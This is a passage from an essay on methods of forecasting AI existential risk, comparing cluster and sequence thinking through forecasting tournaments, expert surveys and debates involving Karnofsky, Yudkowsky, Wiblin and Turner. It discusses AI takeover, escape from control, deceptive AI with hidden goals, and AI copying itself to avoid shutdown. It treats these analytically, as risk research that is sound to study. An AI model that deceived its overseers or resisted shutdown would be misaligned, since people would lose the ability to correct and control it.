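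Karnofsky relied on Nate Silver's account of the research, in which Tetlock says that foxes do in their heads "what you'd do with a whole group of hedgehogs". Karnofsky also compared cluster thinking to software that combines several models, where a programmer would suspect a coding error if one model's answer differed from the others by a factor of ten billion.

The comparison between foxes and cluster thinkers is loose, however. Tetlock's questionnaire measured people's general habits of mind, not how they combined the arguments behind a particular forecast. Hanson's ten steps on cryonics form a chain, but they draw on medicine, economics and other fields, so a fox could have written them. And a hedgehog can defend one big idea with a long list of weak arguments.

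### Why combined forecasts do well

Evidence about combining forecasts bears more directly on the method. Part of the advantage is guaranteed by arithmetic. If forecasters are scored by the square of their error, then

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose one person gives an event a 40% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average forecast is 60%, with a squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the two forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the average forecast always does at least as well as a typical member of the group, though here the person who said 80% did better.

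Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* reports that, across thirty comparisons, an equally weighted average reduced error by about 12.5% relative to the typical forecast that went into it. Tetlock and his colleagues have since tested combinations of human and AI predictions. Simply averaging the two sets gave the best results and worked better than asking the AI to synthesize them, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future*. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

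Adding forecasters can also make a team's forecasts less accurate. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, which is practically a tie, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Unnamed, a critic of Sinick, had suspected that something similar is true of arguments, with the best two or three providing most of the support for a conclusion.

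These results concern groups, whereas a cluster thinker is one person with several perspectives. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy, but only about a tenth as much as averaging in a guess from somebody else. When three weeks passed between the guesses, the benefit rose to about a third of that from somebody else's guess. This suggests that one person can get some of the benefit of a crowd, and gets more of it when their second guess doesn't just repeat the first.

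### Splitting a question into parts

A sequence thinker breaks one question into several. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), using 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Estimating the parts of a problem and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

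A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by multiplying three parts, and is typically off by a factor of two on each, in unrelated directions. The product will typically be off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of a hundred, but worse than one that is off by a factor of two.

Their results therefore give some support to estimating a safety grant's cost per life saved in steps, since few people have any feeling for the answer. They give less support to estimating the probability of a fast takeoff that way. A probability of 20% isn't an extreme quantity, and nobody knows much more about the chance that AI research will speed up enough than about the chance of the takeoff itself.

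People's probability estimates also depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the chance that a random death had natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". When they removed several reasons from the list, the probability people gave to "all other problems" rose from about 8% to only 14%. It should have risen to about 47%, but people largely ignored the reasons missing from the list.

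The experiment about deaths supports the suspicion that listing many routes to an AI disaster makes people overestimate its total probability. The car experiment suggests that people who see only one route will forget the others. None of these experiments tested a chain of conditional probabilities about something unprecedented, which is what Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about.

### The 2022 tournament

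The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the largest attempt to forecast such risks from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The long-range questions could not be scored until 2100, so for those the institute rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

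| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters and experts differed most about AI. Different expectations about when general AI will arrive explain only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave extinction from AI a 0.225% chance, which rose to 1% if they assumed general AI by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption, so it was still six times as high. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from the institute's post with Rose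 Hadshar.

Nobody sorted the superforecasters and experts into cluster thinkers and sequence thinkers, and the two groups differed in other ways. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had probably met the arguments about AI risk long before they made their forecasts. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. If the argument for a fast takeoff were the main source of disagreement, it should have raised only their estimates for AI.

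The tournament's estimates may depend on how the questions were worded. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its staff thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, because the experts already had opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested whether that was true.

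After four months of discussion, hardly anyone had changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but thought it made more sense if people look for confirmation when they no longer expect to be embarrassed by a result. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern also fits someone following a long argument, because the takeoff argument's most unusual predictions are about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

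### Bringing skeptics and worriers together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's next study, which had a smaller group and a narrower subject. For eight weeks in 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics read background material, talked and looked for the reasons they disagreed. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

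Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both thought powerful AI was nearly 90% likely to arrive this century. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans around 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics expected this around 2450.

This is the only one of the institute's studies with direct evidence about style. The worried participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, and wanted evidence of real AI systems doing something dangerous. This difference resembles Karnofsky's distinction between sequence and cluster thinking.

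The researchers had chosen people for their opinions, though, so it is hard to tell whether trusting long arguments led people to worry about AI or whether they came to trust long arguments because one had convinced them about AI. Both groups also started from an outside view. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group observed that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives.

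Participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%.

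### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that four of them concerned AI and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
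|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' picture of AI. But fast progress in language models would produce all four. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for correlated arguments cuts the combined ratio to about 5 to 1. That is still a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

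The superforecasters did better than the experts on green technology, though both groups expected it to advance faster than it did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. People who generally expect rapid change will therefore look like better forecasters on AI than on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

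As in Tetlock's earlier research, individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A median works rather like Karnofsky's limit on uncertain arguments, because a wildly high forecast moves it no more than a slightly high one. So this is good evidence for using the limit to predict things that mostly change slowly.

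The institute also checked whether the most accurate short-run forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were close to zero, so the record can't be used to identify the better judges of AI risk.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked what share of the hard problems in a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro AI would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of fifteen problems and earlier models had together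 solved three.

The panel's next miss came just as quickly. In April and May 2026 it forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

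By then the superforecasters had changed their minds more than the experts. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, they moved up by 0.39 points in nine months, and the experts by 0.20. They now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. This fits the idea that foxes change their minds more readily, though the superforecasters had also started lower and had more to correct.

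AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

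In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd explained his own errors by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI would last or progress would return to its older pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. The speed-up lasted, and on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, AI reached 94% in September 2026, when he had expected 32% by the end of that year.

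Averaging two conflicting models made his forecast less accurate than using only the one that turned out to be right, but more accurate than trusting only the older trend. He couldn't have known in advance which model to choose.

*AI 2027*, the most detailed causal story of the period, did rather well. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and then improving very quickly. Todd reports that events have since moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at. It even underestimated the largest AI company's revenue, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This counts against the idea that detailed stories about AI are worthless as forecasts. But it is one story, which people remember partly because it has held up, and its prediction of a fast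 takeoff hasn't been tested yet.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people who mostly shared that outlook. Half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests of AI's ability, but they expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $16 billion a year, and it reached $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later; people with rival models of the next few decades can make nearly the same predictions for next year.

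*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's latest forecasts of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So the typical expert still thinks a catastrophe on that scale is unlikely, even when told to assume something close to the takeoff argument's first steps. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes an earlier question that made people choose between only three scenarios for 2030. The experiment with the car suggests that this could matter, because people rarely give enough weight to unlisted possibilities.

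### What a better test would need

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

A fairer comparison would assign forecasters to the two styles at random. Half would build one model and follow it to its conclusion, while the other half would list separate considerations and limit the weight of each. Both groups would answer the same questions, including some about sudden changes. Those questions matter most, because someone who always predicts continuity will beat nearly everyone in a quiet period. They are also the hardest to collect, because sudden changes are rare and a researcher who picks examples afterwards already knows how they turned out.

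Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues proposed the easier step of checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't. Most of the questions from their study will have answers in 2030. The researchers left open how much to trust the more accurate group's forecasts about 2100.

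## Does weighing many perspectives push people towards optimism about AI?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and were far less worried about AI than the people who gave such arguments more weight. The skeptics may have judged the evidence better. But weighing many perspectives could also make people less worried about AI whether or not the danger is real, which would be a serious flaw in a method for judging risk.

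### How people could end up too calm

Capping the influence of uncertain arguments mostly restrains alarming ones. People who argue that AI could kill everyone lose most of their influence, because they are making an enormous claim based largely on theory. The cap doesn't affect people who argue that AI will change little, since they rarely claim anything extreme.

Regression to normality could have a similar effect. Everyone alive has only known a world that people run, so human survival seems normal and hardly anyone has to defend expecting it to continue. People who doubt that it will continue need unusually robust evidence before others will act.

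The available comparisons are also skewed. A list of earlier technologies can only include ones that humanity survived, since nobody would be around to list a fatal one. The list would look the same whether people had been safe all along or just lucky. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence, because people live to record them. Even a naive reading of the list doesn't make the danger negligible. A simple rule estimates the risk of disaster in the next case as 1/(n + 2) after n cases without one, which is about 1% after a hundred safe technologies.

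People are most certain about things that happen often. They have good statistics on car crashes and floods, but they have just theory and a few loose analogies for a disaster that can happen only once. If they weight each consideration by how sure they are of it, they will give the least weight to some of the dangers with the highest stakes.

A cluster thinker hopes that errors in different perspectives will partly cancel. These four errors all push towards reassurance, so adding more perspectives of the usual kind won't cancel them.

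### Wiblin's objection

Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised a version of this worry in the comments on Karnofsky's 2014 GiveWell post. He imagined a charity that promotes space colonization when people think the solar system is all there is. It scores five out of five for its possible impact but loses overall to a charity that helps people now. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. The possible impact is now 10²² times as large, but the score can't rise above five, so the space charity still loses by the same margin.

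Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median outcome and makes people more accurate on yes-or-no questions, but that when it fails, it gives too little weight to something hugely important. Its failures would therefore be rare but concentrated in the cases that matter most, so the average outcome could be worse. He also thought that one enormous number can make pure sequence thinkers impossible to reason with. But he worried more about people ignoring scale, so he wanted more sequence thinking.

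Suppose a funder hears 100 strange arguments, each for a different $1 million project. Ninety-nine of the arguments are wrong, but the project backed by the other would do $1 billion worth of good. She would be right 99% of the time if she rejected every argument, but funding all 100 projects would do $900 million more good than it cost. If each project cost $20 million instead, funding them all would lose $1 billion. So whether Wiblin is right depends on how rare the sound arguments are and how much it costs to act on the others, and nobody has good figures for either.

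Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner could rationally respond to the astronomers' discovery in this way. He also denied that cluster thinking trades a better median for a worse average. He intended the example of the drunk man with an excellent reason to jump as a case where sequence thinking is clearly irrational, not just wrong most of the time. On scale, he hoped that some people would explore the issues that seemed most important and strengthen the case for them, and that others could then judge the results by cluster thinking.

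This is a good answer for the space charity, because nobody knows whether the charity has any effect on colonization, and multiplying an unknown effect by 10²² doesn't tell us what it is. The answer is less reassuring when the explorers have to convince funders before a danger arrives. In Karnofsky's own case, that took about eight years.

### "Blind Empiricism"

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Blind Empiricism*, accepted that outside views work well for Christmas shopping and that Tetlock's hedgehogs forecast badly. But he thought many people started to overuse the outside view soon after learning about it, and that some had become afraid to hold any theory at all.

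Yudkowsky described three conversations and warned that his account was biased. In one, he had asked to see the designs of some AI experiments before the results, so that he could test himself by predicting the results. A supporter of MIRI objected, apparently seeing prediction as a substitute for doing the experiment. Yudkowsky considered the practice essential. He argued that once AI is smarter than people, an experiment with unforeseen dangers could kill the experimenters.

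In another conversation, the founder of a company selling what Yudkowsky called "Snowshoes" said he shouldn't expect to outgrow the average company selling "Flippers", a related product. Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products quite differently, and asked how many people would be better off with the new one. The founder thought this sounded too much like fantasy. Yudkowsky thought the comparison had stopped the founder from thinking about who would buy his product and why.

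Yudkowsky concluded that the outside view works best when the new case has similar causes to many past cases and people tend to be too optimistic. When the causes differ, it fails, and people who disagree play "reference class tennis", each insisting on a different comparison. They then need a causal model, even a rough one, to decide which similarities matter.

One reader, Sarah Constantin, defended the founders. She thought it was sensible not to bet a company on a chain of reasoning from a clever acquaintance, and said she set her own freelance rates by guessing and seeing what people would pay. Another reader took a position close to Wiblin's conjecture, granting that intuitions gained from experience probably fail less often than causal theories but arguing that they also seldom do much better than average.

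Constantin's method works because a bad price does little harm and she can change it next week. People can't learn about a fatal danger this way. Yudkowsky explains in a footnote to his essay how AI's track record could mislead them. He expected that, up to some level of ability, making a system smarter would often make it more helpful. Serious trouble would start only when the system became resourceful enough to earn its rewards in ways its operators couldn't foresee. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier trend would grow more confident in it until it broke.

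The dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes the same point with a financier, Bernie Bankman, who pays back his first investors. People who look only at the payments will trust him. They need at least a simple theory of fraud to see why a fraudster would also pay early investors.

This is a fair warning, but people can use it to defend a bad theory as easily as a good one. If AI would be helpful at this stage whether or not it later becomes dangerous, its helpfulness now isn't evidence either way. Someone who thinks it will become dangerous should say in advance what they expect to see before the trend breaks, which is the kind of test Yudkowsky wanted for himself.

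### Three outside views and one causal model

Suppose a woman has four estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. The record of past technologies suggests 1%, the steadiness of economic growth suggests 1%, and a survey of experts suggests 2%. Her own causal model of how AI could escape control suggests 50%. The plain average of the four is 13.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives

(1/99 × 1/99 × 2/98 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.038,

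which is a probability of about 3.7%. The median is only 1.5%. She has learned nothing between these calculations, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the rule for combining the estimates.

She also has to decide how many of her perspectives are independent. The first two estimates, and perhaps the third, may rest on the same assumption that the world will go on much as before. If so, she should combine them into one estimate before comparing it with her model.

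| Rule | Four separate perspectives | Outside views combined into one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.5% | 26% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 10% |

Neither rule favors optimism in itself. If she had started with three causal models at 50% and one outside view at 1%, the plain average would have been 38% and the geometric mean 24%. People who say they consider many perspectives usually have more outside views than causal models, because outside views are quicker to think of. This could make them too optimistic even if their arithmetic is correct.

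But even her low figures don't justify doing nothing. With eight billion people alive, a 3.7% risk means about 300 million deaths on average. A precaution that removed one hundredth of the risk would save about 3 million lives. If other charities can save a life for $5,000, the precaution would be worth up to $15 billion. At a 13.5% risk, it would be worth up to $54 billion. Most research programs cost far less than either figure. She would still need some reason to think that a particular precaution works that well.

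So an optimistic bias in the method matters much less for deciding whether to take AI risk seriously than for deciding whether to take very expensive measures. For example, someone might support halting AI development if they put the risk at 26% but oppose it if they put the risk at 3.7%.

### Caution doesn't always mean optimism

As Karnofsky stressed, limiting an uncertain argument's influence on decisions doesn't make its conclusion improbable. Someone can think an AI disaster is quite likely and still decline to spend more than a quarter of a budget on AI safety.

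This answers the charge that cluster thinkers must believe AI is safe, but it doesn't help much with the practical worry, because a danger does the same harm whether people neglect it out of optimism or out of caution about weak arguments. The cap protects people only if the normal action is also safe. The drunk man's normal action is safe, because he can stay where he is. It is less clear what staying put means for a company about to train a system cleverer than its staff. Building such a system is normal for the company but unlike anything people have done before, so regression to normality could count for or against it.

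The expectation that humans will stay in control also needs defending. In his 2025 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, Harms wrote that the story in which humans remain in power is "vulnerable from many directions", as is the story of an AI takeover. For people to stay in charge, AI must remain too weak to take over, or its makers must give it safe goals and keep doing so while rivals try to undercut them. Someone who demands robust support only for the takeover story will conclude by default that humans stay in control. The fact that both stories are vulnerable doesn't make them equally likely, since one may need much more improbable assumptions than the other.

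Unknown factors can also raise an estimate. Suppose someone's model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, but they think there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case they would put the risk at 20%. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, nearly triple the model's figure. If the model had given 50%, the same doubt would have lowered their estimate only to 47%. Similarly, someone who sees a 10% chance of later having good reason to put the risk at 5% should already put it at 0.5% or more.

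Bentham's Bulldog accepted that the future is hard to predict and that this counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Harms objected that Bentham's Bulldog was still more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. But Harms also thought people on his own side could be too confident. He said a non-expert who finished *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, would be making a mistake, because no single book on such a controversial subject should leave a reader extremely confident. Yudkowsky and Soares had reached their view after years of failing to find solutions, and a reader can't acquire that evidence in the time it takes to read a book.

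### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky started as a skeptic, and in January 2014 he still expected general AI to turn out well. By 2016 he advocated work on AI risk. His summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), lists AI risk first of the three. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, lets readers see what his method contributed.

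He first came across the idea in 2007. He accepted almost at once that extremely powerful AI was possible, that it could be one of the most important developments in history, and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise supported MIRI. He considered this the most important fact about the institute, and a sign that experts had strong counterarguments he hadn't heard. By 2012 he thought he had probably found one, which was that people could build AI as a tool.

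Experts' silence is evidence against an argument only if they have considered it. Suppose someone thinks the argument for AI risk has a 50% chance of being sound. Also suppose that experts have a 90% chance of staying silent if the argument is unsound or they haven't looked at it, but only a 20% chance if it is sound and they have looked. Someone who is 80% sure that experts have looked should lower their confidence in the argument from 50% to 27% on hearing nothing. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that experts have looked should lower it only to 48%.

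Karnofsky had assumed that any important subject would have a community of experts who had thought about it. He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In January 2014 his organization began investigating the subject. In June, the month he published his defence of cluster thinking, he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

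The reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did the most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead it received a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms convincing. He saw no AI researchers use his argument about tools, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

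So Karnofsky's method both delayed the change and made it possible. He had few objections to the basic argument in 2007, and he already knew the book's central argument. He waited about eight years because he trusted an outside view, and he acted when that view turned out to be mistaken. Someone stubbornly committed to one model of the world might have found reasons to dismiss the book's reception. But someone who had simply followed the argument could have started funding research much earlier, when very few people were working on the problem.

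Karnofsky also relaxed the method itself after reading about history and being surprised by how often people had been right through reasoning alone. His main example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to argue for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and an end to laws against homosexuality when many people found such conclusions repugnant. Karnofsky had been very suspicious of simple arguments that had disturbing conclusions but no clear flaws. He now thought people should take them seriously until somebody found a flaw. He still wanted to investigate thoroughly before acting on them, but he would begin sooner and would treat a lack of endorsements as weaker evidence of a mistake than he once had.

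Other factors also influenced Karnofsky. He learned more about modern machine learning, which made transparent, tool-like AI look harder to build than he had hoped. MIRI became better run. He also got to know more effective altruists and shared a house with Beckstead, though he considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. Several of these influences came from people who knew one another and had read the same arguments, so they were less independent than they look in a list. Karnofsky wrote that his new views could be as flawed as his old ones.

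### The 2021 case

Five years later, Karnofsky used several perspectives to argue for taking AI more seriously. In *AI Timelines*, he compared different ways to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain | Over 10% | 50% | 80% |
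| Years and resources spent on AI so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | Over 10% | 50% | About 67% |

The plain average for 2100 would be 57%, so he gave less weight to the forecast in the third row, which by design excludes nearly everything known about AI. He used that forecast mainly to decide how skeptical to be at the start. Thousands of years of failed attempts to build such AI would make success in the next few decades unlikely, but people had been trying only since 1956, so their failure so far was weak evidence against it.

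Karnofsky also addressed regression to normality in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He suggested that when people find a claim "too wild", they are usually making some simple comparison. A founder who expects to build the next Google seems deluded because millions of other founders haven't. Karnofsky thought there was a 15–30% chance that this would be the most important century in history, and the obvious comparison was with all the other centuries. If there are between 1,000 and 100,000 of them, each starts with a chance between 0.1% and 0.001% of being the most important.

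He argued that the lower figures were unfair, because civilization is only about 10,000 years old and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He settled on a starting chance of about one in 1,000. Raising that to between 15% and 30% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. That ratio is large, but ordinary evidence can reach it if enough of it is independent.

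What counts as normal also depends on how far back one looks. Over the past two centuries the world economy has grown by a few percent a year. Over thousands of years its growth has mostly sped up, and extending that longer trend, as one report did, gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky used this result to show that an outside view doesn't have to be reassuring, but he didn't treat it as a real forecast.

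Most of the reports behind Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, so they may share assumptions. Outside experts had reviewed several of them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* later concluded that credible experts had reviewed all but two and that his probabilities were reasonable given the reports' contents, but it couldn't show that the reports were right. The reports and the red-teaming were about when AI would transform the world, not how likely the transformation was to go badly.

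Karnofsky knew that many readers would prefer to wait for a mature field of experts. He replied that there might not be time, and that ideas need some supporters before anyone will bother to refute them. He also advised people to ask of their standards of evidence, "What are some scenarios in which my approach fails", and to pay particular attention to scenarios where they would most want it to succeed. This is very close to Wiblin's worry of 2014. Karnofsky had come to accept some risk of fooling himself so that he could act well when it mattered most.

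Superforecasters have also come to expect more of AI, so other people who rely on track records may be changing their minds in a similar way. Someone can think AI matters without thinking it is dangerous. Still, the shift suggests that outside views can adjust to AI progress, though perhaps only after it happens.

### Many arguments for worry

People can also use many weak arguments to argue for alarm. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, collected separate reasons for concern, each with counterarguments, and asked readers to vote on them. The best known is that people will build AI agents whose goals conflict with their own. Others don't depend on AI agents having such goals. For example, AI might help more people develop catastrophic weapons, or intensify competition that harms everyone. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*,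 a wiki version of the collection, also includes the argument that anything with very large effects probably carries large risks.

Several of these arguments are weak by design, and readers found them weak. One reader told AI Impacts that the list didn't distinguish possible risks from likely ones. The argument from expert opinion, for instance, cited a risk of 5%, but most debates this reader had heard were about whether the risk was below 20% or above 50%. Another, commenting on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, was worried about AI but thought none of the ten explained why very well.

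In the same discussion, someone defending the survey question's wording argued against asking for each argument's likelihood ratio instead, because the ratios wouldn't be independent. Correlation between the arguments could greatly change the result. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 5% and gives each of the ten arguments a ratio of 1.5. If the arguments are independent, the combined ratio is about 58 and the probability rises to 75%. If their correlation is 0.5, the formula for correlated arguments gives a combined ratio of about 2.1, and the probability rises to only 10%.

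The arguments could be correlated because they share a mistake. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argued that many prominent ones do. He criticized early works, including *Superintelligence*, for misunderstanding reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an AI's behavior and uses the scores to adjust the AI's parameters. People often call the score a reward and conclude that the AI will come to want it. Turner replied that the score is only a tool for changing the parameters, so training with it doesn't by itself create a system that seeks high scores.

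He also rejected the "counting argument" for deceptive AI. According to this argument, an AI could have many different hidden goals and still behave well in training, while its makers want only a few goals, so it will probably end up with a hidden one. Turner thought this was approximately no evidence. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so the number of possible bad goals doesn't show how likely any of them is.

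If Turner is right, a person who has heard five arguments about reward-seeking or deceptive AI may have to discard all five at once. But his criticism doesn't affect other items on the list. People could use AI to make weapons, or let competition push them into reckless decisions, whatever an AI learns from its rewards. Turner's criticism also bears on Karnofsky's change of mind, since Karnofsky was impressed that he had seen no convincing criticism of *Superintelligence*. Perhaps the critics he read in 2014 had missed the problem, in which case their failure to refute the book was weaker evidence for it than he thought.

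Lists of arguments can be used just as well to reassure people about AI. Two years before the ten arguments, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed the gaps she saw in the usual argument for AI risk. An AI researcher who described himself as mildly worried answered the ten arguments with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. *Against AI as an existential risk* tried to gather the best arguments on that side, including that long arguments are unreliable. A reader joked that this was a daring point to make in a 5,000-word essay. The same reader thought that collecting everything on one side of a dispute was bound to let in weaker arguments, and would have preferred the best models of the whole question.
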